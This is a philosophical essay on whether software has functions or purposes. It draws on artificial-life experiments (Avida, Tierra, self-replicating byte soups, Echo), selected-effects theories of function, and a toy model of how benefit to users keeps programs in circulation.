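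The researchers rewarded programs that performed EQU or any of eight simpler functions with more processor time, which let them copy themselves sooner. Each function multiplied a program's processor time by 2ⁿ, where *n* is the smallest number of nands the function needs. The two simplest functions therefore doubled it, and EQU multiplied it by 32. A program that performed all nine got 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as much time as an equally long program that performed none.

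| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and six or seven of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

No particular simpler function was necessary for EQU to evolve. With one or two rewards missing, the success rate was 34 percent instead of 46, a difference that could be due to chance. But without any rewards for simpler functions, EQU never evolved, even though the populations in the last row went through about 21 million different programs each, compared with about 12 million when every function earned a reward.

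Lenski and colleagues had a complete record of ancestry, which nobody has for deployed software. In one population they traced the line of descent that led to EQU, which appeared at the 111th step. The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. They replaced these one at a time with an instruction that does nothing, and found that EQU depended on 35 of them. Of those 35, 22 were also needed for at least one simpler function.

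The mutation just before the one that produced EQU destroyed one of the simplest functions and cut the program's rate of reproduction by more than half. A programmer who tested each change separately would have rejected it. But when the researchers reversed this mutation in the first program that performed EQU, the program lost that ability.

The replacement tests show what each instruction contributed, and the record of ancestry shows how it came to be there. In the 23 successful populations, 20 of the mutations that completed EQU would have harmed the program if EQU had not been rewarded, so we can say with some confidence that these instructions spread because they contributed to EQU. This is better evidence of function, by the usual standards in biology, than we have for most organs.

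### Copying without an ancestor

Tierra and Avida both begin with a program that somebody wrote. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether copying could start by itself. They filled 131,072 strings with 64 random bytes each. Each string was also a program, in a language adapted from Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. In the adapted version, 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions, and two of these copy a byte from one place to another.

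In each round, the computer pairs the strings at random, joins each pair end to end and runs the result as one program, which can overwrite any part of itself. The computer then separates the two halves and puts them back. The experiment has no rewards and no reaper to delete programs, so a string can spread only by overwriting others.

To tell when a copier had taken over, the researchers measured how unpredictable the individual bytes were and subtracted the whole collection's compressed size per byte. Random bytes are unpredictable and hardly compress, so they score about zero. Thousands of copies of one program score higher, because the bytes within the program vary but the collection compresses to almost nothing.

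| Conditions | Rounds | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random strings | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random strings and one hand-written copier | 128 | 22% |
| Random strings, no mutations, pairings fixed in advance | 16,000 | about 50% |

There were 1,000 runs of each kind. A copier present from the start takes over within 128 rounds about a fifth of the time (third row). If random strings often contained a copier, short runs would have produced far more than three takeovers in a thousand. Copiers can also arise without mutation (last row). Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arise mainly because the programs rewrite themselves and one another.

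The last row also bears on Lee's phrase "just reactive automata". Nothing random happens in those runs after the start, so the whole collection is strictly a single reactive automaton. Copiers still appeared and spread in about half the runs, so calling something "just" a reactive automaton cannot rule out that copiers will appear and spread in it.

Self-copying programs did not arise in every language. SUBLEQ has a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and may then jump. The shortest copier the researchers could write in it took up 60 bytes, and none arose in billions of executions. When they added a hand-written copier, it often took over. They suspect that copiers in SUBLEQ are too long to arise by chance, although a variant with a 25-byte copier didn't produce any either.

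Once programs had begun to copy themselves, better copiers sometimes replaced worse ones. In a simulation of the Z80, a real processor, the early copiers moved data in a roundabout way. Copiers that used the processor's instructions for copying blocks of memory later replaced them.

In another version, all the code was in one long string and execution could begin anywhere. The copiers that arose there usually had a long stretch of idle code before the part that did the copying. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call this stretch non-functional, but they suggest it was there because a program that starts running in the middle of the copying part usually fails, and the padding makes such a start less likely. The padding also slows copying. If they are right, the padding has a function in the sense used here, as the empty space in a car's crumple zone does. They could have tested this explanation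 by shortening the padding and counting the copies.

### The 2026 revision and the claim about purpose

In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a Google team that included Agüera y Arcas, revised the account of how copiers arise. In 2024 the researchers could detect a copier only after it had taken over, so the 2026 team built a test for individual programs. The test runs a program next to random neighbours for five generations and counts it as a copier if at least 48 of its 64 bytes reliably survive.

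This test let the researchers compare the original process, in which programs rewrote one another, with random guessing. The original process produced a first copier after about 5 million programs on average, while completely random strings took 29 million. But when the researchers made half of the bytes instructions, random strings took only 450,000. When they also made byte 64 more common, because it helps a program find the start of its neighbour, the number fell to 94,000. Mutating existing strings at a modest rate, with the same mixture of bytes, also took fewer programs than the original process.

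Rewriting is therefore enough to produce copiers, as the runs without mutation had shown, but it isn't especially good at producing them. It matters more for their spread, because strings that never interact can't overwrite one another. When the researchers cancelled any interaction that combined too many previously copied pieces, copiers still appeared but no longer took over.

Agüera y Arcas has argued that purpose begins with this kind of copying, though the 2024 paper did not make that claim. The claim is attractive when applied to function. In the random soup, what a byte does has no bearing on why it is there, but after a takeover, thousands of copying loops are there because earlier loops copied them.

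The 2026 results suggest a small correction. If luck can produce the first copier, its copying loop isn't there because it copies, though its descendants' loops are, so function starts one generation after copying. Functions other than copying also need rivals. In one of the 2024 runs, the first copier appeared in round 2,355 but could not cope with zeros in its neighbours. Zeros then spread through the soup, and a new family of copiers took over. If the new copiers won because they tolerated zeros, whatever gave them that tolerance acquired a function that the first copier's parts never had.

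The claim is much weaker as a claim about interests. A copying loop that overwrites its neighbour changes the contents of memory, but nothing in the experiment indicates that overwriting it is good for the loop.

### Comparing with a neutral model

In all these experiments, chance can make a population look organised. Ecologists deal with this problem by building a neutral model, a version of the system in which the differences they are studying have no effect. Any pattern that also appears in the neutral model is poor evidence that those differences matter.

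*The Ecology of Echo* (Hraber, Jones and Forrest, 1997) studies an artificial world whose inhabitants, called agents, have genes made of the letters a to d. An agent must collect enough letters to copy its genes before it can reproduce. When two agents meet, they may fight, trade or mate, depending on whether certain genes of one match certain genes of the other. An agent with the right genes can live by robbing others or trading with them.

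In the neutral version, the computer ignored the matches and chose interactions at random. Two agents fought with probability 1/4, and if they didn't fight, they traded or mated with probability 1/8 each. These probabilities made interactions about as common as in the original. The rules for collecting letters, paying taxes, reproducing and dying by accident stayed the same.

The researchers ran both versions 20 times in worlds of 1, 4, 16 and 64 sites, counting every distinct set of genes as a species. In both, most species were rare and a few were common, as in nature. Both also had more species in larger worlds, roughly according to the formula

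*S* = *cA*ᶻ

where *S* is the number of species, *A* is the area, and *c* and *z* are constants. Someone who had seen only the original Echo might have credited these patterns to selection for clever ways of fighting and trading. The neutral model produced them without any.

The versions did differ in *z*, which after 10,000 cycles was 0.93 in the original and 0.70 in the neutral model. A world 64 times as large would therefore have about 48 times as many species in the original, but only about 18 times as many in the neutral model. This difference is the evidence that the matching genes mattered. Both values are well above the *z* of about 0.25 found on real islands, where the same increase in size would less than triple the number of species.

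The neutral model did not remove all selection. Agents with shorter genes still needed fewer letters to reproduce, so short genes presumably had an advantage in both versions. Hraber and colleagues isolated the effect of one set of genes, and such comparisons usually can't do more.

The Avida study includes a similar comparison. When only EQU earned a reward, mutations could still produce the simpler functions, but these no longer helped a program reproduce. Successes fell from 23 to none, which shows that they had depended on selection for the simpler functions. A neutral version of Tierra could copy a randomly chosen program whenever any program finished a copy. This version might well produce programs of hundreds of different lengths too, but it could hardly produce the cycles between parasites and hosts, because those depend on how the programs affect each other.

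### Whether the purposes are borrowed

People designed every one of these worlds, choosing the instructions, the amount of memory, and sometimes what to reward. A critic can therefore say that any purposes in the programs come from the experimenters, just as an elevator controller's purposes come from its engineer.

This objection is strongest against EQU. Nobody uses the answers that Avida's programs compute. The system checks each answer, rewards the program with processor time if it is right, and discards the answer. Computing EQU benefited a program only because the researchers had put it at the top of their list of rewarded functions, and a different list would have produced different programs. Lenski and colleagues do respond to the charge that they "stacked the deck" by rewarding simple functions, which made the complex one too easy to reach. They reply that Darwin's theory requires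 useful intermediate steps, which is a good answer to that charge but doesn't address who decided what was useful.

A purpose isn't borrowed just because someone chose the environment. A microbiologist may grow bacteria in a flask where the only food is a sugar she picked. If the bacteria evolve a better enzyme for digesting it, the enzyme's function is to digest sugar for the bacteria, whatever she hoped to learn. The sugar feeds them because of its chemistry. In Avida, by contrast, a right answer brings extra processor time only because the researchers wrote that rule into the system, so the programs are more like dogs that get a biscuit for rolling over. But the researchers chose only the task, not the 35 instructions that performed it. Those instructions got their functions within the program from selection.

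Tierra has no list of tricks, and Ray argues that its programs determine their own standards of success, because each has to get itself copied among others that are changing too. He told Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, that apart from the ancestor "Nothing else was predefined except for the physics and chemistry" of the programs' world. This slightly understates his part, since he also wrote the copying routine that the parasites use and decided that programs could run one another's code, which the parasites depend on. He made it possible for the hyper-parasite to capture its parasites' processor time, but he did not decide that it should, so the capture serves no purpose he had in mind.

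Several later systems also do without a list. *Digital Evolution for Ecology Research*, a 2021 review, names Geb and Chromaria among the platforms where success depends only on how the organisms affect one another. It adds that researchers can set up Avida this way, although it isn't the default.

The 2024 experiment goes further, since nobody wrote the first copier. The objection still has some force, because the language has an instruction for copying a byte, and a copier needs little more than a loop around it. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts such systems with the cellular automata of John von Neumann and Christopher Langton, which are grids where each cell changes according to a simple, general rule. There, the machinery for copying has to be part of the pattern that gets copied. But von Neumann and Langton designed those patterns themselves, whereas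 in systems like the 2024 one the designers supplied an instruction that made copiers easy to arrive at by chance. Life didn't start from nothing either, because chemistry already allowed some molecules to act as templates for others.

The objection therefore doesn't apply to the functions of Tierra's parasites and hyper-parasites or of the 2024 copiers. These programs have parts that are there because of what they do, and nobody intended those parts. This doesn't settle whether the programs have interests. Tierra automatically saved successful programs to disk, more than 29,000 kinds in a few days, and Ray could later put any of them into a new world. So the reaper did them no more lasting damage than bankruptcy does to a program that can't pay for processor time.

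## Whether propagation is a purpose

In Tierra, a program has a copying loop because earlier loops copied the programs that contained them, so it is easy to say what the loop is for. Lee makes the much broader claim that propagation is the closest thing to a purpose that evolution has, and that software shares it because software propagates too. To judge this, we need to know how a history of copying can give anything a purpose. Philosophers have answered that question in most detail for animal organs.

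### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed a simple way to tell such effects apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), he held that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because hearts thump.

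Wright meant his definition to cover tools as well as organs, but Christopher Boorse soon found cases it handles badly. Suppose a hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks out the scientist before she can mend it. The leak is still there because it lets out gas, and the gas escapes because of the leak. Wright's definition therefore implies, absurdly, that the leak has the function of letting out gas.

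The selected-effects theory avoids such cases by requiring a history of reproduction. Two of its best-known defences are Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), which restates a definition from her 1984 book, and Karen Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991). Without many of its refinements, the theory is that a part X has the function of doing F if X meets these conditions.

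1. Earlier parts of the same kind did F.
2. Doing F helped to cause the reproduction of those parts, or of whatever contained them.
3. X is a copy or descendant of those parts, and is there partly for that reason.

The leak is not a copy of earlier leaks, so it has no function. A heart meets all the conditions, because earlier hearts pumped blood, animals with good hearts left more offspring, and today's animals inherited those hearts. This also removes an old puzzle about how an effect could explain its own cause. A heart's pumping cannot explain why that heart exists, since it begins after the heart has formed, but the pumping of earlier hearts can.

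In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson (2016) gives several reasons for accepting the theory. It separates functions from lucky accidents. Noses hold up spectacles, but that isn't why people have noses. If the function of zebra stripes is to deter biting flies, as some biologists believe, the theory makes the flies part of the explanation for the stripes. It also allows for malfunction, because a diseased heart that can no longer pump still has the history that made pumping its function.

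Some versions of the theory fit software better than others. Buller quotes Neander's full definition, which refers to the inclusive fitness of an organism's ancestors (roughly, their reproductive success, counting the help they gave to relatives) and to the selection of a genotype. Programs are not organisms and have no genotypes, so Lee could not use this definition as it stands. Millikan requires only a suitable kind of copying, and she applies her definition to words, customs and tools as well as organs. She compares her definition to the discovery that water is H₂O. People could recognise water before they knew any chemistry, and in the seventeenth century William Harvey could recognise what hearts do without having heard of natural selection.

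### A sorting routine

In 2002 Tim Peters wrote a new routine for sorting lists in the Python language, which programmers call Timsort. It finds stretches of a list that are already in order and merges them, so it is very fast on partly sorted lists, as many real lists are. Peters compared it in detail with the routine it replaced. Python's developers kept it through many releases, and Java's developers later adopted it.

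Timsort meets Millikan's conditions. Earlier copies sorted partly ordered lists quickly, so developers put the routine into new releases and another language, and today's copies descend from those. Sorting such lists quickly is therefore one of its functions. Timsort also uses extra memory, but nobody kept it for that, so this is a side effect, like the heart's thump. In 2015 Stijn de Gouw and colleagues showed that Java's version could crash on certain very long lists. We can call this a malfunction rather than just another effect because it stopped the routine from doing what developers had kept it for.

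Garson argues in a 2024 paper that selection sometimes works through minds, as when animals choose mates or people choose tools, but the resulting function depends on what happened in the past, not on what anyone thinks now. On this view, Timsort's function does not exist only in the minds of the developers who deliberately chose it, and it would stay the same even if they all forgot why they kept it.

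Functions can change. Feathers may have spread at first because they attracted mates, later because they kept animals warm, and then because they helped with flight. Godfrey-Smith and others therefore look only at recent selection to identify a trait's function, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Programmers may once have kept a routine because it fitted into a tiny memory, and may keep it now because thousands of other programs rely on it.

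### Propagation as the test

None of these functions is propagation. If we put propagation in place of F, the second condition becomes the claim that propagation helped to cause reproduction, but propagation *is* reproduction. "Timsort spread because it sorted quickly" is an explanation that might have been false, while "Timsort spread because it spread" explains nothing. On the selected-effects theory, the functions are the effects that selection retains, and propagation is the test by which it retains some effects and not others.

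If we treated propagation as the purpose of everything that selection has shaped, we would also misjudge what counts as failure. Suppose a woman writes a program to do her accounts and uses it happily for thirty years, and nobody ever copies it. There is nothing wrong with the program, but there would be if it added up the figures incorrectly, even if a million people had copies.

A few parts, such as ovaries and the copying loop in Tierra, do have the function of propagating something. In its early days the free email service Hotmail added a line to every message its users sent, inviting the recipient to open an account. The company kept the line because it brought in new users. But few parts of a program have the job of spreading it. A spell checker's word list helps the spell checker spread only by helping it find misspellings.

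The same reasoning applies to a whole program. If people copy a spell checker because it catches their mistakes, then on Millikan's definition the program has the function of catching mistakes. It doesn't follow that the program is for being copied. People ask what programs are for, as they do with dairy cows, but hardly anyone asks this about tigers.

Lee didn't need propagation to be a purpose. Godfrey-Smith pointed out in 1993 that on Wright's approach "goals drop out of the picture". Contributing to a goal gives a part a function only if the contribution explains why the part is there, and once we have that explanation, we no longer need to mention the goal. Timsort can therefore have the function of sorting even if evolution has no purpose. This would be a better argument for functions in software than Lee's, and it would not commit him to a "procreative drive".

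### Organisms as agents

Biologists, however, have a respectable way of treating propagation as a goal. In *River Out of Eden* (1995), Dawkins imagined an engineer trying to work out what living things were designed to maximise. Cheetahs seem well designed to catch gazelles, and gazelles seem equally well designed to escape cheetahs, but it would be strange for one designer to want both. Dawkins concluded that both designs make sense if living bodies maximise the survival of their DNA.

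The philosopher Samir Okasha calls a related habit "agential thinking". As the University of Bristol's summary of *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) describes it, biologists treat an organism as if it were an agent pursuing survival or reproduction, and treat its traits as strategies. Suppose each chick in a nest of *n* chicks survives with probability 1 − *n*/10, because the parents can bring only so much food. The expected number of survivors is then

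*n*(1 − *n*/10)

which reaches its maximum of 2.5 when the bird lays five eggs. If we thought the bird was trying to lay as many eggs as possible, we might predict ten, and all the chicks would die. If we thought it was trying to give each chick the best chance, we would predict one. Gardner (2019) defends models of this sort because they give testable predictions, although no real trait is ever quite at its optimum. He adds that anyone who uses them has to specify who the agent is and what its goal is.

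It can be hard to tell whether part of a program helps the program spread. Many programs contain copy protection, which stops people from making copies without paying. This seems to refute the idea that programs behave as if they wanted to spread, because developers keep the routine in order to prevent copying. Lee could answer that the income pays for later versions, so a program with fewer installed copies may have more descendants, just as a bird that lays five eggs can raise more chicks than one that lays ten.

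A better test would be a case in which propagation and profit conflict. Suppose a company plans to abandon a program next year and adds stricter copy protection to earn as much as it can from the last version. This would be a poor strategy for the program, which will have fewer copies and no descendants, but a sensible one for the company. The clear answer to Gardner's question in this case is that the agent is the company and its goal is profit.

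Okasha gives another reason for caution. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks biologists should treat something as an agent only if it has "unity of purpose", which organisms usually have and genes and groups usually lack. An organism's traits mostly serve one end because its genes depend on the same eggs or sperm to reach the next generation, so whatever helps one gene to spread generally helps the others. But some DNA spreads at the expense of the animals that carry it. Some male house mice carry a stretch of DNA called the *t* haplotype, which they pass on to nearly all their offspring instead of the usual half. A male that inherits it from both parents is sterile if he survives.

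Conflicts of this sort should be common in software because its components can spread separately. If programmers use a module in ten thousand applications, the loss of one application hardly affects the module's spread. A heart and a liver, by contrast, survive or die together. The ancestor in Tierra comes closer to unity of purpose, since its 80 instructions normally go into the next copy together.

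Even an organism with perfect unity of purpose may not literally have the goal that biologists attribute to it. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, considers whether such attributions state objective facts, reflect our tendency to see human traits everywhere, or serve as useful heuristics. The calculation about the bird's eggs would give the same result if "trying" were only a convenient way of talking.

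Ernst Mayr, one of the biologists who combined Darwin's theory with genetics, distinguished goal-directed processes from the natural selection that gave rise to them, and this distinction bears more directly on what Lee wrote. In Mayr's view, a process is goal-directed if a program guides it towards an end. He deliberately defined "program" broadly enough to include machines, and one of his simplest examples of a program was the weight inside a loaded die. The development of a bird's egg is goal-directed because the egg's DNA guides it. Natural selection has no such program. It occurs because some individuals have left more offspring than others, and it cannot aim at anything in the future.

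Lee attributes a purpose to evolution, a process that Mayr thought had no goal. Okasha likewise distinguishes treating an organism as an agent from treating natural selection itself as one, as people do when they talk about Mother Nature. Mayr would have accepted that a computer program pursues a goal, but the goal would be whatever its code guides it towards, which for Timsort is a sorted list. He also thought people distrust talk of purpose in biology partly because it seems to involve a life force or to attribute minds to things that have none, and Lee's "procreative drive" is open to both objections.

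### Crystals, fires and rumours

If selection gives purposes to hearts and sorting routines, it may also give them to things that seem to have none. A clay crystal can grow and break into pieces that keep irregularities in its structure as they grow. Mark Bedau argued in 1991 that such crystals could undergo a form of natural selection. Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that duplicates ball bearings when they fall into certain gaps. Smooth bearings fall in more often, so they become more common. The bearings are a good model of software because outside machinery does all the copying in both cases. Yet a crystal that fails to split has not malfunctioned, and few people would say a bearing is smooth *in order to* fall into gaps.

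Garson had a special reason to worry about such cases, because he wanted to drop the requirement that things be copied. On his generalised theory, an effect can also be a function if it caused a thing to last longer than others in its population. His main example was the brain. In Hubel and Wiesel's kittens, the connections from the open eye took over. They did not reproduce, but Garson holds that they acquired the function of carrying visual information to the rest of the brain, since that is why they survived.

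Garson intended his theory for biology, not tools, but if it applied to software, propagation would not be necessary for having a purpose. A bank may have a program that nobody else has copied, with routines that have survived forty years of revision because they calculate interest correctly. By Garson's reasoning, calculating interest correctly is their function even though they have no descendants. Lee's distinction between surviving and propagating would then matter less than he thinks.

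Rocks are a problem for the generalised theory. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks that their hardness is for resisting the waves. Garson first replied that selection needs a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, and scattered rocks do not. Critics then described rocks that grind one another down as they roll down a mountain or turn in a tumbler. Peter Schulte suggested that members of a population must compete, which means that one harms another's chances through the same behaviour that improves its own. The grinding rocks do not compete in this sense, because a hard rock does not improve its own chances by wearing down a soft one.

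In 2024 Garson accepted most of Schulte's idea but thought the definition was too broad, because an animal that fouls a pool while drinking harms other drinkers without competing with them. He also wanted cooperation to count. He now requires the members of a population to affect one another through their use of a common resource, as animals do when one drinks water that another needs, or helps another reach it.

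This excludes the rocks, but it doesn't clearly exclude the crystals, which may take dissolved minerals from the same stream. It doesn't exclude Schaffner's bearings either, if one bearing in a gap keeps another out. Fires are also a problem. Garson lists candle flames among the things that have no functions, but two forest fires may spread towards the same patch of dry brush. If the faster fire burns it and the slower one goes out, the faster fire has outlasted a rival by using a resource they both needed. The older theory handles fires better, because the speed of a new fire depends on its fuel and the wind, not on the fire whose sparks started it, so selection has nothing to preserve.

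Rumours do preserve some details as people retell them. Suppose a rumour about contaminated water has two versions, and people repeat the one with a dead child more often because it frightens them. That detail survives because it alarms people, so on either theory alarming people is its function, whether or not anyone intended this. Spreading need not be the purpose of the rumour itself, just as it need not be the purpose of Timsort.

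Pierrick Bourrat sees no need to exclude rocks and would treat them as an uninteresting case. Garson replies that a definition based on how biologists use the word "function" should not assign functions to things biologists never apply it to. The dispute about software doesn't depend on which of them is right. If crystals and fires can have functions, having one requires so little that Dennett has little reason to deny functions to software. If a common resource is necessary, many programs still qualify, because they compete for what Lee calls "the attention and nurturing of humans" in his essay on Plato and the Nerd. His example is Microsoft, which started including a free browser with Windows around 1995 to eliminate its competitors.

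Garson's requirement has an odd result, as an objection by Bourrat shows. Lewontin's two strains of bacteria had more broth than they could use, so neither affected the other's access to food. On Garson's theory, the traits that made one strain multiply faster therefore acquired no function, although selection favoured them. Garson has made functions depend on something close to the competition that Dennett thought important in neurons. But two browsers can compete for users without needing them in the way that an animal needs water.

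### Functions without a history

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejected the assumption, shared by Wright, Millikan and Garson, that a part's function explains why the part is there. He thought functions explain what a larger system can do. The heart has the function of pumping because its pumping helps to explain how the body supplies its tissues with oxygen, and we can give that explanation without knowing where hearts came from.

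On this account, Timsort had a function on the first day it helped a program to put a list in order. Millikan would agree, though less directly. She allows a new thing to have a "derived" function, which comes from the function of whatever produced it, here Peters's intention to write a fast routine. The accounts differ more sharply over the random strings of bytes from which copiers arose. By Cummins's standard, the loop in the first copier already had the function of copying, whereas on the selected-effects theory only the loops in its descendants did.

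Millikan accepts the even stranger result that if scattered molecules happened to form an exact double of a living person, the thing pumping blood in its chest would have no function, because it would have no history. She compares it to fool's gold, which looks enough like gold to deceive people. Many philosophers consider this result a serious objection to her theory.

Cummins avoids that result, but he has to accept that a great many things have functions. On his account, clouds have the function of producing rain in the water cycle, although, as Millikan says, they have no purpose. If we are explaining how a program crashes, the bug that crashes it has a function too. His account also has no place for malfunction, since a heart that can no longer pump has lost that function. It suits a programmer reading unfamiliar code who wants to know what each part contributes, but it leaves open whether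 any part is *for* something, which is what Dennett and Lee disagree about.

Cummins admitted that a function can explain why something is there if a person put it there deliberately. A sundial has a pointer because somebody wanted it to cast a shadow. Even then, he thought, the cause was the maker's belief about what the pointer would do, not anything the pointer did. In a footnote he described the closest thing to an exception he could think of, in which a designer notices a part doing a job in one system, concludes that a similar part would do that job in another, and puts one in. Java's developers did this with Timsort. Cummins seems to have thought such cases rare, but programmers do this every day, so his objection to the selected-effects theory is weaker for software than for hearts.

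### Reasons that nobody had in mind

Dennett held a view similar to the selected-effects theory. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, he distinguishes two senses of "why". "How come?" asks for a cause, and "What for?" asks for a reason. In parts of the Arctic, frost sorts stones into neat circles, and we can sensibly ask how come, but not what for. Dennett thought that natural selection brought reasons into a world that had contained only causes. A bacterium's reason to swim towards food is one of his free-floating rationales, like the reason for a moth's eyespots.

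If selection produces free-floating reasons for bacteria, Dennett needs some principle to deny them to software that selection has shaped. He might say that the reasons for software are not free-floating because a programmer has already thought of them. That is true of Timsort, since Peters knew exactly why it was fast, but not of the hyper-parasite in Tierra or a page layout that has survived twenty experiments without anyone understanding its appeal. A reason also doesn't disappear when somebody thinks of it. A moth still has a reason to have eyespots after a biologist has worked out what that reason is.

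Dennett can't dismiss a program's purposes as merely borrowed from people, because he argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that our own purposes are borrowed too. He imagined someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and has himself frozen inside a robot that can find energy and avoid danger until then. The robot gets all its goals from its owner. Dennett took up Dawkins's idea that people are survival machines built by their genes, and concluded that we are in much the same position as the robot.

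A more promising principle is that a reason has to be good for someone. The eyespots benefit the moth, whereas Timsort's speed benefits the people waiting for a sorted list. But this principle is awkward for Dennett, whose theory of memes holds that a catchy tune can spread because of features that benefit the tune itself, whether or not they benefit the people who hum it. By that reasoning, a sorting routine can also benefit from being fast.

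I think his best answer would be to distinguish two kinds of benefit.

A tune benefits only by being copied more. A bacterium that finds sugar also leaves more copies of itself, but it would fall apart without food. Dennett could therefore accept that bacteria, memes and some software all have free-floating reasons, and still say that only the bacteria have anything at stake. He would have to give up the claim that software parts have "no purposes or reasons", if he ever made it, but he could keep his contrast between cells and the parts of computers.

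### What Lee's argument establishes

Lee's argument adds little about purpose as *intention*. Peters meant to make Python faster, and he would have meant this even if nobody had copied the result. Lee says in *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?* that earlier software shapes a programmer's purposes, which is probably true, but they are still the programmer's purposes.

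Lee's argument works much better for *function* than for purpose. Some components are there because of what earlier copies of them did, and doing it is their function in the same sense that pumping is the function of hearts. This needs to be shown for each component, since others are there by chance or because a programmer has only just written them. Functions will also vary. Timsort's function is sorting, and only an unusual component, such as Hotmail's invitation, has propagation as its function.

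A component's ancestry doesn't show whether it is *goal-directed*. Timsort is goal-directed in a modest way because it produces a sorted list from any starting order, but we know this from how it works, and a routine that somebody wrote yesterday could do the same. A procreative drive would be a tendency to get copied despite obstacles. A Tierra parasite that searches its neighbours for a copying routine has a little of this tendency, while Timsort does nothing to get itself copied.

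The argument also doesn't show that a component has interests of its own. Evolutionary biologists sometimes say that a trait is in an organism's interests, meaning only that it increases the organism's fitness. If Lee used the word in this way, successful software would have interests, but so might clay crystals. In the sense that matters to Dennett, even an animal's interests can conflict with its propagation. While mating, a male redback spider somersaults onto the female's fangs, and she often eats him. Males that she eats tend to father more of her offspring, so selection favours the habit, but it hardly seems good for the male. A sorting routine's long record of propagation is therefore no evidence that it has interests.

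## How benefit to users keeps software in circulation

Lee argues from software's record of propagation, and he also tries to explain that record by how software benefits people. In *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?* he says of a new program that "if it is not beneficial to humans, it likely fails to propagate". This makes benefit more or less necessary for propagation, but not sufficient. A program could help many people and still die out if that help did nothing to produce more copies.

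### From a benefit to a new copy

Lee describes a feedback loop. He doesn't set it out in full, but it needs something like these steps.

1. A program does something useful for people.
2. They keep using it, and some of them pay for it or recommend it.
3. The money and attention support programmers, who repair faults and keep the program working as the computers around it change.
4. Because the program still works, more people install it and other programmers reuse its code.
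5. The new copies and the new programs help more people, and the loop starts again.

Suppose a shopkeeper pays for an invoicing program because it saves her an evening a week. When the sales tax rate changes, the company that sells the program uses money from her and its other customers to pay a programmer to update it. Her invoices stay correct, and her accountant is impressed enough to recommend the program to another shop.

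Lee gives income as his example of a benefit in both of his replies to Dennett, but it goes to the software's users in his essay on Plato and the Nerd and to software engineers in the Viewpoint. The shopkeeper may earn a little more because of her free evening, but only the programmer's income pays directly for the update. Benefit to users keeps the loop going only if some of the value gets back to whoever maintains the program.

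Lee got the idea from the historian of technology George Dyson. On the FUTURES Podcast, Lee recalls reading in Dyson's *Turing's Cathedral* about a tour of a Google data centre. Its thousands of servers made Dyson think of a living thing that nurtured the people looking after it.

Dyson had published a similar thought several years before the book, in an essay about a visit to Google that was also titled *TURING'S CATHEDRAL* (Dyson, 2005). He had wondered for thirty years how anyone would know that a true AI existed. It might accumulate unexplained wealth or try to secure its own power supply, but he suspected that the real sign would be "a circle of cheerful, contented, intellectually and physically well-nourished people" around it. He admitted that nobody could test this yet.

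A simpler explanation for the contented people at Google is that advertisers were paying the company a lot of money. Users got search results, advertisers got the users' attention, and the staff got salaries and free lunches. The loop worked even though the people who benefited from searching didn't pay for it.

In *Turing's Cathedral*, Dyson (2012) writes that programs "secured unlimited resources" by representing what people value most, such as music, friendship, money and sex. "Secured" suggests that the programs were trying to get something. Put more plainly, people wanted music and bought machines that would play it, which is all that Lee's loop requires.

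Software can also receive funding before it benefits anyone. Miller and Drexler point out in *Comparative Ecology* that investors can support something that is failing now because they expect it to succeed later. Natural selection can't do this, since a change for the worse usually leads to extinction before any later improvement can make up for it. A new program may therefore survive for years because investors expect it to succeed, and during that time its users' satisfaction explains little about why it is still in circulation.

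### A model with invented numbers

A small model helps to separate the ways in which benefit can affect the number of copies. All its figures are invented. In each period, every 100 copies in use lead to 10 new installations, because people recommend the program or see someone else using it, and users drop 5. If *a* is the rate of new installations and *d* is the rate at which users drop the program, then after *t* periods the number of copies is

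*N*ₜ = *N*₀(1 + *a* − *d*)ᵗ

If *a* = 0.10 and *d* = 0.05, the number of copies grows by 5 percent per period, so 1,000 copies become about 1,629 after ten periods.

Now suppose maintenance lapses. The program does its job as well as before when it runs, and people still recommend it, so *a* doesn't change. But it begins to crash on newer computers, and users drop 15 of every 100 copies each period. The total shrinks by 5 percent a period, and after ten periods 1,000 copies become about 599.

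| Case | New installations per 100 copies | Dropped per 100 copies | Copies after ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance continues | 10 | 5 | 1,629 |
| Maintenance lapses at the start | 10 | 15 | 599 |
| Maintenance continues, but nobody new installs the program | 0 | 5 | 599 |
| Maintenance lapses after five periods | 10 | 5, then 15 | 988 |

Of the two programs that end with 599 copies, one still attracts new users but can't keep them, while the other keeps nearly all its users but attracts no new ones. Real benefits can also do more for retention than for adoption, or the reverse. A backup program is most useful when a disk fails, so people have a strong reason to keep it but little reason to talk about it. Lee tells Rorotoko that the success of a change to software depends less on its technical excellence than on whether it can "go viral". This claim is about adoption, and it fits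 badly with his claim that benefit drives the whole loop, unless people only pass on what helps them.

In the last row, the program is losing 5 percent of its copies every period, yet it has almost as many after ten periods as it had at the start. Anyone who compared only those two totals would miss the decline.

So far the model has assumed that maintenance either happens or doesn't. In Lee's loop, revenue from the copies has to pay for it. Suppose upkeep costs $6,000 a period and each copy brings in $5, so the program breaks even at 1,200 copies. If it starts with 1,300 copies, it brings in $6,500, keeps its programmer and grows to about 2,118 copies after ten periods. If it starts with 1,000, it brings in $5,000 and loses its programmer, and as the number of copies falls, there is even less money to hire another. Each user gets the same benefit at the start in both cases.

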